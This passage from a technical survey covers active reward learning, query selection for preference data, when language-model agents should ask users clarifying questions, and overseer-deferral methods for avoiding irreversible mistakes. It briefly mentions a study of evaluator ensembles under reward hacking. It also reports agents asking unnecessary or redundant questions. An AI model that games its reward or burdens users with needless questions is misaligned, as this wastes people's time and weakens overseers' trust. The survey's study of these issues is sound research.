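| Cherry or pear | 0.95 | 0.72 bits | 0 |
| Apple or corn | 0.73 | 0.16 bits | 0.23 |

Asking about the cherry and the pear gives the robot over four times as much information about the reward as asking about the apple and the corn, because a large difference in value makes the answer more reliable. But the answer is useless, because the robot will bring back the cherry and leave the pear whatever the person says. If it asks about the apple and the corn, it can take the route with the food the person says they prefer. Compared with choosing a route at random, it gains 0.5 when the answer is correct and loses 0.5 when it is wrong, so the answer is worth 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.23. Disagreement and volume removal score the two comparisons equally, and mutual information scores the cherry and the pear higher.

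Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method of Lindner and colleagues, looks for information about the difference between good policies. Let Ĝ(π) be the agent's belief about the return of policy π, and let D be the answers so far. The agent begins with a set of policies that might be best. It finds the two whose difference in return is most uncertain,

(π₁, π₂) = argmax H(Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π′) | D),

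and then asks the question q whose answer y should reveal most about that difference,

q* = argmax I(Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂); (q, y) | D).

Here H is uncertainty, as before, and I is mutual information. In the food example, the cherry adds the same amount to both returns and cancels out, so a question about it scores zero. Lindner and colleagues use the difference in return rather than just which policy is best, because it hardly matters which of two policies is better if they have almost the same return.

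To find policies that might be best, the agent draws several reward functions from its belief and trains a policy for each. This takes a lot of computation, but much less than the full VOI calculation. Lindner and colleagues found that an older rule, which updates the policy for each possible answer, was too slow to run on their larger tasks.

In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, IDRL's regret was 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen by mutual information about the reward. With a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. IDRL asked about the parts of the corridor that mattered for its next policy, while the other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor. IDRL's reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

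IDRL did less well in some other tests. On a simple driving task, it was only slightly better than mutual information about the reward. With neural networks and 1,400 comparisons on eight standard robotics tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few, including one with a running robot called HalfCheetah. A program gave the answers in all these tests. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward model trained for one task may not generalise well to others. For example, if the robot later moves to a kitchen where it can reach the pear, it will have learned nothing about the pear.

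*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) describes other research that criticized rules based on uncertainty about the reward model's parameters and proposed a rule based on regret.

### A guarantee on the number of questions

A designer can't tell from these experiments how many questions a new task will need. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2022) prove an upper limit on that number for a simpler kind of question, in which the overseer labels a single action in a given state as good or bad.

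The agent first explores without any reward and records the states and actions it meets. It then builds a list of questions for the overseer one at a time, each time adding the recorded action on which two possible models of the overseer could differ most while nearly agreeing on everything already on the list. The choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers, so the overseer can label the whole list in one sitting.

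Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most on the order of

H · dim² / Δ².

H is the length of an episode, and dim measures the complexity of the set of possible models of the overseer. For a model that is linear in d features, dim is at most proportional to d. Δ measures how far the overseer's reliability exceeds chance. It is 0.3 for an overseer who is right at least 80% of the time and 0.1 for one who is right at least 60% of the time, so the limit is nine times higher for the less reliable overseer.

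The limit doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is or how close to the best policy the agent must get. Since every action is either good or bad and the overseer is always better than chance, enough answers let the agent label every recorded action correctly, with high probability. Any remaining loss comes from limited exploration, and exploring requires no answers. The proof doesn't cover borderline actions on which the overseer's answers are close to random. It also assumes that the true model of the overseer is among those the agent considers.

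### Redundant batches and overconfident models

An agent that sends questions in batches can waste most of them. If it takes the ten highest-scoring pairs, all ten may cover nearly the same question, such as how close a car should drive to the one in front. The first answer would have lowered the scores of the other nine, but the agent has already sent them. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) therefore proposes choosing batches of questions that are informative and different from one another.

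The software library *APReL* (2021) offers several ways to choose a batch of varied questions. One sorts the candidates into as many clusters as there are places in the batch and takes the central question from each. Another starts with a larger set and removes questions until the right number remain. A third uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets with varied members. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* reports the best performance with the third method.

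Overconfidence is harder to notice. If all the models in an ensemble make the same mistake, the pair gets a disagreement score of zero, and the agent never asks the question that would correct them. An ensemble of three models is especially likely to miss a mistake, because its votes can split only three to none or two to one. The agent can partly check for overconfidence by measuring calibration, which means testing whether predictions given a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. It has to do this on pairs that it did not select by disagreement, or it will never test the cases in which its models agree.

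In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) reduce the computation needed to represent a neural network's uncertainty. They train the network briefly on a small set of answers and find the directions in which its parameters change most. The agent then keeps a belief over only 200 numbers that describe movement in those directions. It updates this belief after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate from noisy measurements. The agent can draw 100 different reward models from the belief, whereas an ensemble of 100 would require training 100 networks.

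Zhou and Biyik tested their method against four others, including an ensemble of five networks, on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, and repeated each test 12 times. Their method predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the others and took about a fifth of the ensemble's training time. On the one task where they tested calibration, it did best on one of two measures and came second to the ensemble on the other.

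The tests also compared rules for choosing questions. Only mutual information matched or beat random selection with all five methods. Disagreement did not, which suggests that the small ensemble was not the only cause of the poor results in 2017. However, when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, the active methods all produced similar policies. A program supplied the answers in the main tests. When many human annotators answered instead, none of the methods predicted preferences well, because the annotators disagreed with one another and the new method assumes a single set of preferences.

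### Learning what a particular person wants

Choosing questions well matters most when each answer takes a lot of a person's time. In Park and Collins (2026), *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, the intended users wear assistive robots such as exoskeletons. To answer each query, a user tries a new control setting, which the study assumes takes two minutes, and compares it with the previous one. A setting's effects on a particular user's body aren't known in advance, so the agent must learn one model that predicts these effects and another that predicts how much the user values them.

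Mutual information picks the setting whose predicted effects would reveal most about the user's preferences, but those predictions may be wrong. Park and Collins propose Boundary Lookahead. For each candidate setting, the agent simulates the possible effects and answers, updates its models of effects and preferences, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain across a group of other settings that the user might or might not prefer to the current one. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers also reduce uncertainty about settings other than the one being tested.

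The rules were tested on 30 simulated users with eight physical effects to consider. The next table shows how many queries the agent needed to get its error rate in predicting preferences down to 10%.

| Rule | Queries needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Even 413 queries would be a lot to ask of one person, but the number depends heavily on how fine the distinctions are. When the test left out pairs that the user valued almost equally, Boundary Lookahead needed only about 50.

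Mutual information lost its advantage as the number of physical effects grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to choose queries in regions with little data, where the candidate reward models gave different predictions only because each extrapolated differently. After 1,000 queries, mutual information and Boundary Lookahead led to about equally good final settings when every setting was available. Boundary Lookahead did better when the agent had to reuse what it had learned under 210 different restrictions on the settings. Park and Collins have not yet tested the method on people.

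Merker and colleagues start with what a person has already taught the robot. Someone who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but pay no attention to how close it passes to another person. A robot that takes the demonstration at face value concludes that this distance doesn't matter, and it uses its early questions to correct the mistake. Their method identifies the features that the teacher neglected and makes the robot completely uncertain about them. It keeps the robot's belief about well-taught features and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple, have almost no effect on the reward. The robot then uses mutual information to choose its questions, which leads it to ask about the neglected features.

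In simulations with two tasks, this starting belief improved the reward of the behaviours the robot ranked highest by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the 20 configurations.

Merker and colleagues also tried the method on 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task. The corrected belief and a short explanation of what the robot was unsure about each led to significantly better rewards, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told the robot which features the teaching had neglected, so the study didn't test whether it could identify them. In some simulations with explanations, performance began to fall as the number of questions grew, because people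 who attended only to the neglected feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

### Preference data for language models

Developers also use comparisons to train language models. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they do not train a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, relative to a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. The language model then implies a reward for each reply y to a prompt x,

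r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where π is the current model, π₀ is the fixed copy and β is a constant. A selection rule can use this implied reward in place of a separate model's prediction.

*ActiveDPO* (2025) selects comparisons using the language model's gradients, which show how each example would change the model's parameters. It compresses these gradients to save computation and storage, and reports efficient learning across several models and datasets. Other researchers have borrowed rules from the statistical theory of experimental design. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantees for those rules mainly cover the worst case, and gives one that adapts to the difficulty of each problem.

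A direct comparison with random selection was less favourable to active selection. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions. Each model wrote several replies to a prompt, and another AI model judged selected pairs. The active rule first chose the prompts on which the language model was least certain what to write, then chose the pairs of replies to those prompts with the largest gap in implied reward. Random selection used the same number of judgements.

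The active rule gave no consistent advantage in how often the judge preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own replies were already varied and relevant enough that a random sample was sufficient for training.

Active selection did help prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, for harmlessness under two of the judges, its average score on general ability tests fell by 9.6 and 12.4 points with random selection. With active selection, the score rose by 0.1 under one judge and fell by 0.4 under the other. The averages for random selection combine runs that collapsed with runs that did not. The gaps between random and active selection were much smaller for two stronger models. With a weak judge, a model could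 win over 90% of comparisons while losing more than 10 points on the ability tests, so the judge's verdict was not a reliable way to detect these failures.

These results are strong evidence against one rule, tested on fairly small models. The rule selects pairs with a large gap in implied reward, where the language model already strongly favours one reply. Selecting by mutual information would often avoid such pairs because the agent can predict the answer. The study therefore does not show whether mutual information, or a rule that makes each batch more varied, would beat random selection, or whether the result would be the same for much larger models.

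Beating random selection would not show why a selection rule worked. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a stricter test for a rule that selects the prompts on which several AI judges disagree most. These prompts may be harder than average, and training on hard examples might help whether or not the judges disagree. The plan therefore includes control groups of prompts with similar initial scores, as well as a random group of the same size. The pilot has so far produced only the random comparison.

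### When careful selection is worth the computation

Careful selection is worthwhile if the answers it saves are worth more than the computation it adds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that computing cost about $25. At those prices, a rule that halved the number of comparisons would save $18. If it also made training take four times as long, as IDRL did in its tests with neural networks, it would add $75 in computing costs. Careful selection is easier to justify for an exoskeleton user. Boundary Lookahead needed 545 fewer queries than random selection, which would save about 18 hours of a person's time at two minutes per query.

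Choosing comparisons carefully is less worthwhile when the judge is an AI, because the developer can often buy more random comparisons for less than careful selection would cost. It is also less worthwhile when training the agent is the main expense. In *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022) worked on tasks such as designing molecules, where calculating one reward can take minutes. They calculated the true reward for only a small share of the states the agent visited. They trained only one agent, because training several policies to choose queries, as IDRL does, would have been too slow.

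## Deciding when a language-model agent should ask its user

People regularly give language-model agents new tasks, and their instructions often leave out something that matters. An agent told to book a flight to London may not know the user's budget or the latest acceptable arrival time. It can guess from past bookings and choose a flight, or it can interrupt the user to ask.

Deciding when to ask a user resembles ARL, because the agent learns what a person values by asking and each question takes some of that person's time. However, an ARL agent can use one answer in many later rounds, whereas a user's answer about a flight may help with only one booking. A language-model agent can also ask anything it can put into words, so there is no fixed list of queries and replies to evaluate. Its beliefs are harder to determine than those of an ARL agent, which stores its probabilities and updates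 them by Bayes' rule. A language model has to produce probabilities in response to a prompt, and a different prompt may produce different ones.

### Estimating a question's value with a language model

The method that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Value of Information* applies the VOI calculation using an ordinary language model, with no extra training. The builder supplies a list of final actions, a score for each action under each thing the user might want, a cost per question and a maximum number of questions. The agent then follows the procedure set out earlier for calculating VOI, with the language model supplying the questions and probabilities:

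1. It prompts the language model for the probability of each thing the user might want, given the conversation so far.
2. It has the model write a few candidate questions, such as five yes/no questions in a guessing game.
3. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply under each possible intention. The agent weights these predictions by its belief to get the probability of each reply. It uses only yes/no or multiple-choice questions, which keeps the list of replies short.
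4. For each reply, the agent adds the question and the imagined reply to the conversation and prompts the model for new probabilities.
5. It calculates each question's VOI minus its cost. If the best result is positive, the agent asks that question, updates its belief with the real reply and returns to step 2. Otherwise, or when it reaches the maximum number of questions, it takes the best action.

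Suppose the agent must choose between two flights with the same airline, as in an example from *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Flight A is cheaper and lands at 3 p.m., while Flight B lands at 9 a.m. The agent believes with probability 0.3 that the user must arrive by noon. If so, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If not, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.6. Asking the user a question subtracts 0.05 from the value of whichever flight the agent books.

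If the agent acted now, it would book B, because it expects a value of 0.72 from B and 0.70 from A. It considers asking what time the user needs to arrive, and predicts a 90% chance that the reply will match the user's real need.

| Reply | Probability of reply | New belief that the user must arrive by noon | Best flight | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "By noon" | 0.34 | 0.79 | B | 0.92 |
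| "Any time" | 0.66 | 0.05 | A | 0.95 |

The average over the two replies is 0.94, so the VOI is 0.22 and the net gain is 0.17 after subtracting 0.05 for asking. A question about the user's favourite airline has a net value of −0.05, because the answer would not affect the choice between these flights. The agent therefore asks about the arrival time and books a flight after either reply. If the user says "any time", even a perfect second answer would be worth slightly less than the 0.05 subtracted for asking. If the user says "by noon", a second answer of the same quality would not change the choice.

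The table follows Bayes' rule, but Dong and colleagues' agent gets its reply probabilities and its new beliefs from separate prompts, so they may be inconsistent. If the model treated each reply as certain to be true, the VOI would be 0.28 instead of 0.22. The new beliefs would then average 0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0 = 0.34, although the agent started at 0.30. Under Bayes' rule, this average must equal the starting belief, so a builder can use this check to find questions that the agent is misjudging.

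### How well the method works

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. In the guessing games, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, or diagnose one of 15 diseases from a real patient's description, worth 10. In the flight task, it saw a user's last five choices and had to predict the next one from three options. In the shopping task, the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the request.

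The next table gives GPT-4.1's scores after subtracting a penalty for asking questions. The guessing score combines ten animal games with one diagnosis. The table shows the fixed-number and confidence-threshold methods at whichever setting scored best, which favours them.

| Method | Guessing, cost 0.01 | Guessing, cost 0.05 | Flights, cost 0.01 | Flights, cost 0.05 | Shopping, cost 0.01 | Shopping, cost 0.05 |
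|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Prompt to ask when needed | 10.26 | 2.89 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| VOI | 14.14 | 9.07 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

VOI did best on flights, where it asked 1.5 questions on average and earned as much reward as always asking four. In the shopping task, asking added little, and not asking was better when the penalty for questions was higher. Dong and colleagues report that VOI matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show that it fell short in at least four.

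Two of those four were guessing games with Gemini at higher penalties per question. At a penalty of 0.10, VOI scored 1.38 and the best threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, VOI scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Unless this loss was chance, the VOI agent overestimated what the answers would be worth. Looking only one question ahead can't explain the loss, because with accurate estimates it can make an agent stop asking too early but never too late.

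### When the user can correct the agent

The calculation so far assumes that the agent's action ends the matter. Often, though, the user can look at the result and say what is wrong with it, which also tells the agent what the user wants. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), called REVOIR, includes this information in the value of acting:

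- Value of acting = expected reward now + expected reward from acting again after a correction − expected cost of the correction.
- Value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and the reply.

The agent asks only if asking first has a higher expected value than answering now. One test question was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the 1947 film and a 30% chance that they mean the 1994 remake. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking which film the user means subtracts 0.1. If the agent's answer is final, answering now has an expected value of 0.7 and asking first has a value of 0.9, so it should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer and the correction subtracts 0.1, answering now has an expected value of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9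 = 0.97, so it should answer.

In this simple case, acting first is better whenever the chance of a mistake times the penalty for correcting it is less than the penalty for asking. Here the product is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. If the penalty for a correction were 0.5, the product would be 0.15 and the agent should ask. Cancelling a flight can easily be five times as bad for the user as answering a question, and some actions can't be reversed at all.

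To apply this to open-ended requests, REVOIR has a language model propose five things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It simulates a reply or correction for each meaning, and estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely meaning.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The score runs from 0 to 1, and "requests" counts the agent's questions plus the user's corrections. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to reason before each action. The information-gain method differs from REVOIR only in valuing a reduction in uncertainty instead of a better answer.

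| Method | Questions, final answer | Score, final answer | Requests, correctable answer | Score, correctable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |

The differences in score are small, and even a model that paraphrased the correct answer scored only 0.619. The clearer result is that REVOIR made fewer demands on the user when corrections became possible, while the other interactive methods made more. When answers were final, a majority vote over 20 ReAct attempts scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR, but processed more than three times as much text.

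The second test was a simulated kitchen in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked.

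Relying on corrections works only if the user notices the mistake. In a small check of the simulator, people playing the user accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulator had rejected, and most of those ten conflicted with the user's intended meaning. An agent can make mistakes easier to spot by stating its assumption before it proceeds. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response from asking and from not noticing the gap. The agent can also cover several meanings in one answer. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, direct answers that listed the actors from every version scored higher than any method that asked questions, although the scoring did not penalise length.

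### Whether current agents ask too much or too little

In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues took long tasks that agents could usually make progress on, deleted one or two details from the instructions, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. They tested the agents on 285 altered tasks, including some where the agent could work out the missing detail itself.

How often agents asked depended heavily on the model and the type of task. On tasks that required a range of software tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the programming tasks when it could ask and 69% when it couldn't, whereas Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% either way.

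Pu and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too many questions, partly because it gained less per question than most of the other models. But whether a question is worth asking depends on how much the interruption bothers the user, so a low average gain doesn't show that the questions weren't worth asking. Better evidence is that an AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked any.

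More recent models still miss many gaps in users' instructions and often ask about things users have already stated. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information tasks, where users left out the most requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models, 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had omitted and 53% something the user had already stated. *iPrefBench* (2026) similarly finds that agents on mobile phones phrase their questions well but often don't recognise when to ask them.

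More reasoning does not reliably help an agent decide when to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above low, the model asked very few questions. They suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer without checking whether it had understood the request.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 user sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic cautions that these figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and some of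 these interruptions might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first.

### Training agents to ask

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their method uses reinforcement learning, with one reward for asking at the right time and another for asking a useful question.

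A simpler approach is to reward success and limit the number of questions. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a programming model with 7 billion parameters on problems with ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions. Each question reduced the model's reward by a penalty, which rose whenever the average number of questions exceeded a set limit. They chose the limit and let training find the penalty that enforced it.

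Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per problem and its programs passed 69% of the tests on average. With a budget of 0.75, the better of two runs asked 0.78 questions and passed 76%. Budgets of 0 and 0.25 made the model worse than before training, and budgets above 1 brought no further benefit. Some of the improvement came from better programming. When both versions asked exactly one question, the trained model scored 7 points higher, which could be due to better questions, better code or both.

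CLEAT measures a question's value by running the agent from the same point in a conversation, several times with the question and several times without it. The difference in average score is the question's value to that agent. For example, if the agent succeeds in 60% of runs with the question and 45% without it, the value is 0.15. Ordinary value of information (VOI) instead assumes that the agent will make the best use of the answer. Under CLEAT, an agent that ignores answers gains nothing from them, so a question's value changes as training improves the agent. A second model, the controller, learns to predict these values and decides when the agent should ask.

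Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with 13 other methods in ten settings, and it had the highest average score in every one. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best of the other methods and 49.2% for a VOI method with a tuned threshold. Without the controller, the trained model still scored 59.5%. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by between 1.3 and 6.7 points. The method needs a simulated user whose conversation it can replay many times, and the researchers have not tested whether the results hold for real users.

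Training can also reduce the number of questions an agent needs to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about software tasks, favouring questions that were relevant and users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

### Setting the cost of an interruption

A question delays the task and breaks the user's concentration, and too many may make the user trust the agent less. Most methods simplify these effects. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. REVOIR applies no penalty up to a word limit, then increases it in proportion to the extra words, reaching 1 at twice the limit. This penalty accounts for reading and writing but not for the interruption. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents an interruption budget for each task and also collects people's judgements of how burdensome the conversations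 are.

A builder can start by measuring failed tasks and questions in minutes of the user's time. If the user needs 30 minutes to redo a failed task and one minute to answer a question and refocus, then the penalty for a question is about 0.03 on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0.

To test whether agents respond to such costs, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive. In 300 trials, the agent asked the waiting user 266 questions, and the answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points. It asked the executive 124 questions, which raised the score by 16.7 points. On average, each answer from the executive added about 0.40 of a completed task, while each of the 142 additional answers from the waiting user added about 0.19. Those additional questions were therefore worth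 asking only if an interruption cost less than about a fifth of a completed task.

### Choosing between a threshold and VOI

A confidence threshold is easier to build than VOI, since the agent asks until it is, say, 90% sure. But it doesn't account for the stakes. In the guessing games, an agent that stops at 90% still expects to lose 0.1 points on an animal and 1 point on a diagnosis. Each question deducts 0.05 points, so the expected loss equals the deduction for two questions on the animal and 20 on the diagnosis. In one example from Dong and colleagues, an agent with a 90% threshold stopped after nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the VOI agent asked 13 and got it right.

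A threshold may work as well as VOI, as it did in the shopping task, if every task has similar stakes and the builder has past cases for tuning the threshold. Dong and colleagues call VOI parameter-free because it needs no threshold, but the builder must still set the penalty for asking and the value of each outcome. A mistake in either can lead to as many bad questions as a badly chosen threshold.

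Both methods depend on the language model's probabilities. Dong and colleagues found that these were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes mattered most. A builder can test calibration on past tasks where the user's real wishes are known, and compare the gain the agent expected from each question with the actual gain.

Several patterns in an agent's records suggest that something is set badly:

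| Sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Expected gains from questions are larger than actual gains | The model is overconfident, or its imagined users answer too clearly |
| Raising the query cost hardly changes the number of questions | The query cost and the task scores are on different scales |
| Trivial and serious tasks get equally many questions | The scores don't reflect the stakes |
| Users keep correcting the same kind of choice | The query cost is too high, or the model is too sure of its first guess |
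| Users often reply that any option is fine | The agent is asking about details that don't affect the outcome |
| Questions concern facts in the request or in files the agent can open | The agent isn't checking other sources before it asks |

Builders can prevent some of the faults in the last two rows by filtering questions before they reach the user. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, keeps only questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) forbids questions about data the agent could retrieve with its own tools.

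## Asking before an action that cannot be undone

Unlike naming the wrong film to a user, a fatal mistake in surgery cannot be corrected. Basic ARL does not protect against such mistakes, because the agent has to take an action before it can learn the action's reward.

Even a small risk adds up over a long task. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster for 10,000 steps is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. To raise that chance to 99%, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

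*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows why an agent can't solve this problem alone. Suppose action a earns a reward of 1 on every step, while action b leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that learns only from its own experience can't tell which environment it is in until it has risked the trap, so no algorithm does well in both. Most performance guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can always recover or that it starts afresh after each episode.

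An overseer can remove the difficulty if the agent asks what to do before it acts, instead of asking how good its action was. The procedure then becomes:

1. The agent picks the action it would take and checks whether past answers show that this action is acceptable here.
2. If they do, it acts alone.
3. If they don't, it asks what the overseer would do and does that. If the answer is slow to arrive, it takes an action that it knows to be safe in the meantime.
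4. It records the answer for use in similar situations.

The main formal results differ in how the agent carries out the check in step 1.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy's agent knows the reward of each state but not where its actions lead. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the overseer behaves in it. On every step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the overseer and sees what the overseer does.

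The agent draws a hypothesis from its belief and follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the overseer might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because Kosoy assumes that the overseer never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates to the overseer. In the example with two actions, one delegation is enough, because the overseer takes action a, which rules out the environment where a leads to the trap.

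The overseer must also have some minimum probability, ε, of taking the best long-term action. This requirement is weak, because someone who picks at random among ten safe actions can meet it while earning little reward. The agent can still learn to do much better than that person.

Let H be the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For a given list of hypotheses, total regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most as H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret rises 1,000-fold and the bound on delegations only tenfold. Both bounds grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so the method suits short lists. The proof assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that the true environment is on the list.

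### Assuming the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible environments, including ones that never return to the same state. Their agent selects world models in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

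The agent decides whether to defer to the overseer by sampling one model of the world and one model of the overseer from its beliefs, then using them to estimate the reward the overseer would get. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the overseer's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a high enough β keeps the agent from causing an event that has never happened. For any such event, the agent's list includes a model that matches reality until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Past experience can't count against this model, and the high β keeps it among those the agent considers. The agent expects no reward after causing the event, so it does something else or defers.

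Let w be the probability that the agent initially gives to that model. The probability that the agent never causes the event before the overseer does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is 0.01, setting β to 0.9999 guarantees a probability of at least 99%, but setting it to 0.95 guarantees nothing. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, if it is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. But the result covers good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent probably won't try a harmless new method until the overseer does.

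The agent is an idealisation that would take far too much computation to build, and the proof doesn't establish how long the agent needs to match the overseer. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a stronger performance guarantee for an agent that can consult several mentors. The agent's regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. The agent also avoids triggering any given simple event until a mentor does. A version that a computer could run remains future work.

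### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of how similar two situations are instead of beliefs about the world. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities for the actions the agent takes over all T steps gives its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its regret is the overseer's chance minus its own. Ordinary learning algorithms only need their average regret per step to fall towards zero, which permits any number of mistakes over a long enough task. This agent's total regret must fall towards zero as T grows. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the overseer's choices.

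The paper relies on an assumption called local generalization. If an agent uses the overseer's action from one situation in another, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption and a perfectly safe overseer, the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches certainty in the worst case if the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

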